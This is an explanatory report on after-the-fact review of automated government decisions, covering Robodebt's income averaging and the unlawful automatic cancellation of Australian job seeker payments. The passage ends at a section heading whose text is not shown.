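# What courts and ombudsmen reveal about overseeing automated state decisions after the fact

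## How tribunals, courts and ombudsmen review decisions made by software

Governments use software to set benefits, raise debts, pay staff and choose which claims to check for fraud. An automated decision is a public body's decision that software makes, or settles in practice even if an official signs it. Australian social security law has let computer programs make decisions since 2001, before the current interest in artificial intelligence. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts that permit automated decisions. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs much of the benefit system, had deployed 58 automations. They had handled 44.46 million claims, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

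Tribunals, courts and ombudsmen are independent bodies that review decisions after an agency has made them. When software makes a wrong decision, the person affected usually has to notice and object. All three bodies developed to review human officials, whose mistakes tend to differ from one official to the next, whereas software repeats its mistakes. The Attorney-General's Department warned that considerable harm can occur before complaints stop unlawful action, and gave the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts.

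### From a claim to a notice

In an invented example, a rent supplement pays 300 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of wages above 400 in that fortnight. The agency may ignore some of the wages if the reduction would cause hardship. Maria, a shop worker, types her rent and her employer's name into an online form, and the employer's payroll file supplies her wages, 500 dollars. The software then applies business rules, which are instructions that turn a law or policy into steps it can carry out. It subtracts 400 from the wages, halves the remaining 100 and takes the result from 300. Maria should receive a notice awarding her 250 dollars.

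Suppose the payroll file lists the same pay twice. The software counts wages of 1,000 dollars and awards nothing, although every step of the calculation is correct. For this sort of reason, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, recommends that people have a chance to dispute data from third parties.

Or suppose the data are right but a programmer has left out the 400-dollar threshold. The software halves all of Maria's wages and awards her 50 dollars. It also underpays every other claimant with wages below 1,000 dollars. This is a systemic error, a fault in the system itself that repeats in every case of the same kind. A correct rule can also become wrong if Parliament raises the threshold and nobody changes the code. The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to link each business rule to the section of the Act it comes from, and to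 keep old versions of the rules so that backdated decisions follow the law that applied at the time. The guide also recommends that policy staff help run test cases, because publishing the rules does not show whether the code applies them correctly.

An error in a rule's legal basis is harder to find. If the agency's policy manual counts a loan from Maria's sister as wages but the Act does not, the code can match the manual and still be wrong in law. Testers who compare only the two won't find the mistake, however many cases they run.

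The power to ignore some wages is discretionary, so the decision-maker must consider the person's circumstances, including hardship. If the software has no step for hardship and an official approves its letters in batches, nobody has considered Maria's. A human override, an official's power to replace the software's result, helps only if somebody uses it. The Attorney-General's Department describes practice ranging from officials who weigh data that a computer has merely extracted to officials who sign a recommended decision with no significant analysis of their own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) explains that Australian Acts typically treat the computer's decision as that of a named office-holder. This makes the office-holder legally responsible, even if they have never opened Maria's file.

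### Fixed rules, risk scores and learned models

The software that calculates Maria's supplement applies fixed "if this, then that" rules, as does most automation in the Australian federal government. Anyone who has the rules and the file can redo the calculation by hand, but the rules are hard to get.

A scoring system instead gives a person or claim a risk score, which determines whom officials investigate. The DWP's Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, which Counsel describes, scores every recipient of housing benefit and sends local authorities a list of people to review. The score does not itself reduce anyone's payments, which makes it difficult to challenge in court. Under the main federal statute, Australian courts generally review only "decisions" that are final, or operative and determinative, so an intermediate conclusion usually does not qualify. Maria might have nothing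 to challenge until an investigation ended in a cut.

Learned models take their rules from past data instead of from a programmer. In an example from the Attorney-General's Department, a model trained on earlier applications for a payment for "charitable purposes", and on their outcomes, would infer whether a new application qualifies. If the earlier outcomes were biased, the model can repeat the bias, and even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. Learned models can also produce risk scores. The DWP's Advances Model, in use since about 2022, learned from past fraud cases and scores claims for advance benefit payments. Staff review the claims that score above a threshold.

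### Four routes of challenge

The details vary by country. Australia's federal system offers all four of the usual routes.

Internal review comes first, and strictly speaking it is not independent. Maria asks the agency to look again, and a staff member works from its file and anything she adds. The reviewer can replace the decision, but only for her claim. A payslip would clear up the duplicated wages within minutes. Internal review is poor at catching the missing threshold, because a reviewer who enters the same facts into the same software will get the same 50 dollars. Even so, some cases must go through internal review before the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal decisions, can hear them.

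In merits review, a tribunal decides the person's case afresh on the facts and the law. The Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) called this "stepping into the shoes" of the original decision-maker. The Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024 and covers decisions under more than 400 laws and regulations, but only where the legislation gives it the power. Anyone whose interests a decision affects may apply. Under the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024*, the agency then normally has 28 days to hand over a statement of reasons and every relevant document it holds, including documents that legal privilege would otherwise protect. The Tribunal can also summon witnesses. These strong powers should extend to relevant business rules and computer records, if someone in the hearing thinks to ask for them.

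Maria continues to receive 50 dollars during the review unless the Tribunal orders otherwise. The Tribunal can affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it can either substitute its own or send the matter back to the agency. A substituted decision counts as the agency's own, but applies only to Maria's supplement.

The 2024 Act gives such rulings a somewhat wider effect. The Tribunal's President can send a case that raises a significant issue to a guidance and appeals panel, and other members must generally have regard to the panel's decision in similar cases. The agency has no such duty, and no claimant has an automatic right to the panel, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox notes in *The Administrative Review Tribunal* (2024). If the agency and Maria agree on the outcome, the Tribunal can decide in those terms without a hearing. That decision cannot become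 a guidance decision, and the Act does not require written reasons for it. An agency could therefore pay Maria in full and avoid a reasoned ruling that later claimants could rely on.

In judicial review, a court asks only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The affected person can bring the case, and in some countries a campaigning organisation can too. Courts work mainly from documents and written statements. They can order an agency to disclose more, but a claimant often has to know roughly what to ask for. If Maria wins, the court will usually cancel the decision and leave the agency to make it again, but the court's interpretation of the law will bind the agency in later cases. Some legal systems also allow class actions, in which one lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint can win money for the whole group.

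Many challenges end before a judge rules. Hall (2022), in *A Judge Over Your Mechanical Shoulder*, a thesis on British judicial review, recounts two from 2020. The Home Office abandoned a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants took it to court. The exam regulator dropped an algorithm for awarding school grades after a public outcry and the threat of a lawsuit. Neither dispute produced a ruling that would bind other agencies. Earlier research had found that judicial review had limited effects on routine decisions by human officials, but Hall argues that automation may change this. This is plausible because one correction to the code affects every future case, while a judgment about human practice has to reach thousands of officials. Whether agencies make the correction is an empirical question that Hall leaves open.

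An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies and can usually recommend action but not order it. Complaining to Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman is free, and a welfare agency or relative can complain on someone's behalf, according to AustLII's *Complaining about Commonwealth Decision Making*. The Ombudsman may decline to investigate. The office can also investigate without an individual complaint, which is called an own-motion investigation, though some ombudsmen elsewhere lack this power. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Investigations Policy*, these investigations generally concern systemic issues, and the office can compel documents and answers and recommend changes to the law.

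An investigator with those powers can ask what happened to every claimant with wages, which a tribunal deciding Maria's case does not need to do. But an ombudsman has less power once the investigation is over. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman own motion investigations* (2021) explains that the agency sees a draft report and comments on it, and that the Ombudsman chooses whether to publish. In New Zealand, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, an ombudsman's recommendation is not binding, although the ombudsman can take the matter to the Prime Minister.

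### The legal grounds

A tribunal conducting merits review can find that 250 dollars is the right figure, but a court must find a legal fault before it can intervene. Most challenges to automated decisions rest on one or more of the grounds below, though their names and tests differ between countries.

| Ground | Meaning | How it could arise in Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | The agency had no power to do what it did | The Act does not let the agency count a loan as wages |
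| No adequate evidence | The facts do not support the result | The only proof of 1,000 dollars in wages is a duplicated entry |
| Discretion not exercised | The agency applied a fixed rule where the law required a choice | Nobody considered hardship |
| No fair notice or hearing | The person could not learn the case against them or answer it | The agency cut the supplement and gave no reasons |
| Irrationality | No reasonable agency would have decided in this way | The software treats a missing payslip as proof of high wages |
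| Discrimination | The agency treated a protected group worse without lawful justification | A risk score sends foreign nationals to fraud checks more often, for no good reason |
| Breach of privacy | The agency collected or used personal information unlawfully | The agency used Maria's medical records to score her claim |

Lawyers often plead several grounds together. Hall records that those who prepared the challenge to the school grades argued that the process exceeded the regulator's powers, was irrational and discriminatory, and broke data protection law and the required procedure.

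The ground of a challenge affects how many people a successful ruling can help. If Maria shows that the evidence was inadequate, she gets her money and the agency keeps using the software, but if she shows that the agency had no authority to count loans, the same reasoning applies to everyone whose loan it counted. A challenger can also dispute whether an agency has the authority to use software at all. Australia still had no general statute on automated decisions in September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* to create one.

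Discretion is the least settled of these grounds. Courts have long objected when officials follow a policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. Australian Senate committees now check bills for automation that would have this effect, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026). But the courts have not definitively decided whether a human must exercise every discretion personally, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate discretions without independent legal advice.

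One claimant's file can reveal a missing threshold but not whether a model refers one nationality more often than another. Proving that kind of discrimination requires figures for the whole population, which the agency holds. Counsel reports that the DWP's own analyses of its Advances Model found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was in a couple.

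### Five dates and the review delay

How well review worked in a given case depends partly on when things happened, and five dates make one case comparable with another:

1. The first affected decision, when the fault first produces a wrong result for somebody.
2. The first outside warning, when a person or body outside the agency points out that the decisions may be wrong.
3. The first official finding of error, by a tribunal, court, ombudsman or other public body.
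4. The end of the decisions, when the agency stops making them or corrects the fault.
5. Payment to those affected, when refunds, arrears or compensation begin to reach people.

The review delay is the time from the first wrongly affected decision until such decisions stop. Suppose the software without the threshold goes live in March 2020, and a welfare rights group writes to the agency that September. A tribunal finds in Maria's favour in May 2021, but the agency does not correct the code until February 2023 and starts paying arrears that November. The review delay runs from March 2020 to February 2023, which is 35 months. Of these, 21 come after the tribunal's finding, so a faster tribunal would have shortened only the first 14.

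Some of these dates are less certain than others, because records of early warnings are incomplete and an agency's own staff or lawyers may have known of the fault before any outsider did. Where an agency is still making the disputed decisions, the delay has no end date yet.

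## Australia: Robodebt and debts raised by averaging income

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used software to claim at least A$1.763 billion in welfare debts from about 433,000 people. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, recorded that the government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaged income.

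The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the social security law. A tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, but Human Services kept using it for another 32 months.

### How averaging produced a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink by the fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how the software compared the two:

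1. It took the person's annual wages from tax office records.
2. It divided those wages evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the averaged amount with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the averaged amount was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person did not show this, the department demanded repayment of the benefits it considered overpaid.

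A hypothetical student, Daniel, is eligible for a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above $400. He works full time for eight fortnights over the summer, earns $15,600 and claims nothing while working. For the other 18 fortnights he studies, truthfully reports no wages and receives the full benefit. His employer keeps him on its books all year, so the tax record shows one job lasting 26 fortnights. The software divides $15,600 by 26 and gets $600 a fortnight.

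| Dollars per fortnight | Eight fortnights of work | 18 fortnights of study |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | 1,950 | 0 |
| Averaged wages | 600 | 600 |
| Benefit Daniel received | No claim | 500 |
| Benefit due on actual wages | No claim | 500 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | No claim | 400 |
| Supposed overpayment | 0 | 100 |

Over 18 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to 1,800 dollars, although Daniel owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to 1,980 dollars.

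The result depends on the dates in the tax record. The software often spread wages over the employment period the employer gave, according to the Royal Commission's report, as extracted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If Daniel's employer had listed only the eight fortnights he worked, the software would have found no debt. A casual worker with irregular shifts would still have been at risk, even if the dates were accurate. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission explains on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people outside standard full-time work, particularly students, because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

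Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, an internal guide to the Royal Commission's findings. Averaging therefore almost never gave the right figure, although some of these people had still been overpaid by a different amount.

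The law allowed averaging only in narrow circumstances, or where other evidence showed that the average matched the person's real income, such as the recipient's confirmation that their pay had been steady. Otherwise, an averaged figure could not prove a debt. Inadequate evidence is usually a fault in one person's case, but here the error was systemic because the software relied on the same inadequate evidence every time.

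### How the burden of proof moved to the recipient

Before 2015, Centrelink staff seldom averaged income, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. When tax records differed from reported earnings, a compliance officer examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from the employer. The department reviewed about 20,000 such files for each financial year. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added five more years. According to extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the planned savings depended on handling nearly all of these cases online, with as little staff involvement as possible.

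The department therefore stopped looking for the missing evidence and asked recipients to supply it. Recipients were given a gross income figure and a period of employment, which might be wrong, and had to provide details to contradict them. The events could be five years old, and nobody had told recipients at the time that they would need to keep their payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, carried no contact number.

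An official still had to be satisfied by law that a debt existed, but in practice the department used the averaged figure if the recipient didn't respond. In a pilot in May and June 2015, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. The Royal Commission called the results alarming because they implied that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a general manager stopped it from going to her.

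The department could recover a debt by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts, and it also used debt collectors. In 2017, after heavy public criticism, it added a manual step before averaging could produce a debt, but the staff member who carried it out had no more evidence than the software did. Between 52 and 66 per cent of debts involved averaging over the three financial years from 2017–18, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary.

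### Legal advice before the scheme began

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A February 2015 memo to the Social Services minister, Scott Morrison, said the proposal would need a change in the law. The version of the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the following month did not mention averaging and said the way the department assessed income would not change. The committee approved it, and Parliament never changed the law.

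Both documents became important in 2017, when the Ombudsman asked for the scheme's legal basis.

### Tribunal rulings that the department neither appealed nor followed

A recipient who lost at internal review could apply for merits review by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced in 2024. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. He ruled against Robodebt debts four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

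Carney was not the only tribunal member to reject averaging. The newspaper reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 decisions, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances, but the Commission found that it had not considered the relevant statutory provisions and legal principles. The tribunal rejected averaging in about four out of five of these 545 cases. Some 433,000 people had unlawful debts, so very few of them got a ruling on averaging.

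Each ruling bound the department only in that case. Human Services could accept it, correct that debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, but an appeal to the second tier would have made the case public. Claimants who had won had no reason to appeal. The people who lost in the other 114 cases could have appealed, but most tribunal applicants have no lawyer, so in effect the department controlled whether the legal question went further.

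The rulings also had little effect inside the department. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, monitoring the legal principles in them or raising significant ones with senior officers. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of internal reviews at Human Services, admitted to the Commission that she had never read the key 2017 ruling. The department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, had a summary of it by May 2017. Early in 2018, Musolino told a new department head, Renée Leon, about another of Carney's decisions. When Leon asked whether the department had made an error, Musolino said it had not.

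The tribunal did not renew Carney's appointment in September 2017. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney told The Canberra Times that leaving let him criticise the scheme publicly some months earlier. His April 2018 journal article on the legal problem, together with another tribunal decision, prompted Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft advice in August 2018 concluded that averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. Carney's article seems to have influenced the department more than his rulings did, because officials could read it.

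### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an own-motion investigation into the scheme, including whether it followed the law. The Attorney-General's Department has summarised the Royal Commission's findings on the sequence of events.

On 16 January, Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. One of the officials then asked for a new opinion from a lawyer who had worked on that advice. The new opinion supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that it was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

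On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Officials drafted a reply with both pieces of advice attached, but the Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, decided to withhold the 2014 advice. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman's investigators the February 2015 memo, which mentioned a change in the law, and the investigators wrote again to ask about it. On 1 March, Social Services sent them both pieces of advice and falsely said that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. Social Services also held back the instructions to its lawyers for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the advice dealt with essentially the same scheme.

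The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, criticised the scheme's planning and the way the department had communicated with recipients. On legality, the Ombudsman relied heavily on a letter from the head of Social Services, who wrote, without having checked, that the department was satisfied the scheme met legislative requirements. The Ombudsman's staff had drafted a passage on legality, but the published report left it out. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism.

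Ministers and officials later cited the report as an endorsement. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission, nine years later, summarises it as a finding that the scheme met legislative requirements. This shows how easily people can mistake an ombudsman's silence on a legal question for approval.

The deception only partly explains the failure. By 1 March the investigators had the 2014 advice, the memo about legislation and a second piece of advice that contradicted the first. They sent out their draft report nine days later. In the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*, a Senate committee quotes the Royal Commission's view that "deficiencies in the Ombudsman's own processes" also weakened the investigation. The Commission thought the acting Ombudsman could have taken steps to get the legal question resolved, and should in any case have published the passage on legality. Carney's first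 ruling came two days before the draft report went out, but the tribunal had not published it.

Much the same thing happened in 2019, when the Ombudsman was checking whether Human Services had carried out the 2017 recommendations. Leon objected that a section on legality in the new draft report could prejudice a court case that had just begun, and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section. On 27 March, government lawyers gave her department draft advice that the claimant in that case had good prospects. Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman, who gave her an advance copy of the final report two days later.

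### Masterton, Amato and the end of averaging

Madeleine Masterton applied to the Federal Court for judicial review of her debt on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated it. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. The draft advice of 27 March recommended getting a senior opinion, possibly from the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions. The department took five months to prepare and send the request.

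Deanna Amato filed a similar case on 6 June. The Solicitor-General's opinion of 24 September concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In October a barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. The minister responsible, Stuart Robert, learned of the Solicitor-General's opinion only on 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

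The Federal Court made consent orders in Amato's case on 27 November, eight days after the announcement, meaning that both sides had agreed to them. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), the court declared that averaged tax information could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed a debt under the relevant sections of the Act. The declaration concerned only her debt, and the court had not heard opposing arguments on the point, but the same reasoning applied to anyone whose debt had no other evidence behind it.

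The *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that other checks should have stopped the scheme "long before the Federal Court found it unlawful". The dates suggest that the court played a smaller role than this wording implies. The two lawsuits led the government to seek advice that it could not easily ignore, and because of that advice it stopped averaging before the court had ruled. The government later cancelled the averaged debts and refunded the money it had recovered.

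### The class action and the Royal Commission

On the day of Robert's announcement, lawyers filed a class action in the name of Katherine Prygodicz and others, seeking compensation for people who had lost money or suffered distress. The government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, and the court approved a settlement of about 112 million dollars in June 2021. Divided equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, this would have been less than 300 dollars each, in addition to their refunds. The court observed in its 2021 judgment, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

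The claimants had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but they settled without seeing much of the evidence. In August 2022, after a change of government, a Royal Commission began work under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify and require documents to be produced. This one released many thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action.

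In her July 2023 report, Holmes described Robodebt as neither fair nor legal, and found that officials had colluded to hide its lack of a legal basis. She heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and she was confident that there had been other such deaths. The Commission estimated that the scheme cost about 971 million dollars and saved about 406 million, far less than the 4.77 billion in savings in the budget.

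Holmes found it disheartening that the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work had not presented "any hindrance" to the scheme's continuing. Hundreds of people won at the tribunal, so the criticism is harsh on it if it refers to individual cases, but it is accurate about the scheme as a whole.

To address these failures, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the new tribunal publish first-tier social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and that both departments have systems for bringing such decisions to senior officers. It recommended that agencies have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman log communications with them during own-motion investigations. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules available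 to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

### The corruption finding of March 2026

The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates serious corruption in the federal public sector. In March 2026 the Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation, and that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

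The Royal Commission found that Wilson did not disclose the 2014 advice at the January meeting, according to the findings reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. It also found that she knew the department's later explanation of that advice to the Ombudsman was false, and that she took part in a deliberate decision to withhold the lawyers' instructions, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

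The anti-corruption body cleared the other four, who included Morrison and Musolino. It also cleared Catherine Halbert, a Social Services official, although the Royal Commission had found that she knowingly misled the Ombudsman. The two inquiries therefore disagree about how many people were at fault, but both found that a senior official deceived the Ombudsman.

Neither Wilson nor Withnell faces a referral to prosecutors. The National Anti-Corruption Commission may find corrupt conduct on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions and statements from its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and the Commission concluded that the remaining evidence was insufficient. It made no recommendations, saying the government had already carried out the relevant ones from the Royal Commission.

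### The settlement of June 2026

Two members of the original class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used the Royal Commission's documents to seek an appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. An official commits this civil wrong by knowingly or recklessly acting unlawfully while intending, foreseeing or recklessly ignoring the harm. The government agreed to a new settlement before the court heard the appeal.

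Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, calling the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The government must pay up to 475 million dollars in new compensation, plus up to 73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid an averaged debt can usually take a fixed 1,750 dollars without proving any loss. Others with averaged debts can receive 1,000 dollars if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

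Because the parties settled, no court has tried the misfeasance claim. Beach thought it would not have been easy to prove what individual officials knew, though the case was stronger from 2017 onwards. If the claimants had proved it, he saw little difficulty in holding the government liable for its officials' conduct.

The money will not reach everyone, because people had to register this time, which they did not have to do in 2021. About 116,000 had registered, a rate of around 34 per cent. Beach treated the figure as neutral, noting that many of those affected may struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Any money left in the fund goes back to the government. Of the 475 million dollars, 35 million goes to the company that financed the reopened case. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, about 13 years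 after the scheme began.

### Did review work in the end?

A defender of the system could argue that oversight after the fact worked. The tribunal correctly decided most cases that depended on averaging, two lawsuits ended the practice, and the government refunded the money and is now paying substantial compensation. The victims also got a fuller public account of what went wrong than most victims of administrative errors in any country.

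But the review delay lasted 52 months, from July 2015 to November 2019, and 32 of those months came after Carney's ruling, when an independent tribunal had identified the fault. A faster tribunal would have helped only a little. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the median tribunal case involving Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, took 16 weeks in the year to May 2024.

The legal argument hardly changed in that time. Social Services' own lawyers had raised it in 2014, and Carney, Clayton Utz and finally the Solicitor-General came to much the same view. But in 2019 claimants took the question to court, where the government could lose in public on a point that would affect every averaged debt. That depended on individuals being willing to sue, more than three years after the scheme began. Nothing in the system required anyone to bring such a case, however often the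 tribunal rejected averaging.

Compensation depended even more on chance. The ordinary process ended in 2021 with refunds and 112 million dollars in compensation. The much larger sum resulted from documents that came out only because a new government set up a Royal Commission. If the old government had stayed in office, the 2021 settlement might well have been final.

The two departments bear most of the responsibility, since they received every ruling and could have stopped the scheme at any time. The tribunal had no power to stop it, and the courts could not act until somebody sued. The Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme, and although officials deceived the office, it still had enough information to say publicly that the scheme's legal basis was in doubt.

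The recommendations after 2023 address many of these weaknesses, but they still rely on agencies being willing to learn from decisions against them. In 2024, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four federal agencies and found that none had a public strategy for learning from tribunal rulings. In many cases, the agency sent documents but did not attend the hearing. In October 2024, Social Services announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law on income apportionment, a different calculation method, instead of a tribunal decision that had cast doubt on it.

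## Australia: job seeker payments cancelled after the law had changed

While the Royal Commission was investigating Robodebt, the government was unlawfully cancelling other people's benefits. It cancelled job seekers' payments 985 times between April 2022 and July 2024, affecting 964 people. Parliament had changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The fullest account is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports on the cancellations.

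### From a first demerit to a cancelled payment

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must complete tasks known as mutual obligations, such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these obligations through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system of escalating penalties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Organisations contracted by DEWR, called providers, set the tasks and record failures for most job seekers.

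A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. The usual sequence runs as follows:

| Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1st | The job seeker moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone |
| 3rd | The provider interviews them about whether they can meet their requirements |
| 5th | Services Australia assesses the same question and, if it finds them capable, moves them to the Penalty Zone |
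| 6th | They lose one week's payment |
| 7th | They lose two weeks' payment |
| 8th | Services Australia cancels the payment, and they must reapply and wait four weeks |

A person returns to the Green Zone after meeting every requirement for six months in the Warning Zone or three months in the Penalty Zone. A person also returns if they are found unable to meet the requirements in the interview or assessment.

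Few recipients can easily go four weeks without a payment. In 2025 the main unemployment benefit was generally between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight, while one estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at $978.

### "Must" becomes "may"

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* provided that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a person who had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. A Services Australia officer considered the excuse and, if it was inadequate, recorded the failure, and the software then immediately cancelled the payment. This was consistent with the Act because there was nothing left to decide once the officer had rejected the excuse.

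On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". The officer now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum for the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. Even if this person had no good excuse, four weeks without income would be a severe penalty for being a few hours late.

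Nobody changed the software, so the payment still stopped when an officer recorded a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officers did not consider the new question themselves either. Automation was not unlawful in itself, but neither a computer nor a person had exercised the discretion, so the case did not depend on whether a computer can exercise one.

### Why neither agency noticed

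DEWR had given the instructions for drafting the amendment, but it thought the new wording only described existing practice better. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. DEWR later said the new wording was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came closest to catching the mistake. In April 2021 its staff asked DEWR about the removal of "must" from the draft bill and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR replied that the bill was not intended to change any processes and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its work. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Ombudsman how it had concluded that its work would be unaffected.

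The agencies' quality checks missed the error for the same reason. DEWR tested whether new versions of the software matched its business rules, but the Ombudsman saw no assurance that these tests also checked it against the law. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff believed automatic cancellation was lawful. More testing of this kind would not have helped, because both agencies were checking the software against their own misreading of the Act.

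Individual appeals were also unlikely to expose the fault. A job seeker could challenge a cancellation at the tribunal, but Services Australia's standard letter didn't make this easy. The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that the letter gave no detailed reasons and put the information about review in small print at the end. A person who did appeal would probably have argued about their excuse, because the officer had asked about nothing else. Neither report mentions a tribunal case that identified the missing discretion.

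The software had other faults. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and a second error with the same effect emerged in 2021. Together they affected 1,165 people. DEWR released the fixes in August and September 2023, but these caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the whole system and concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

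### Ten months from warning to pause

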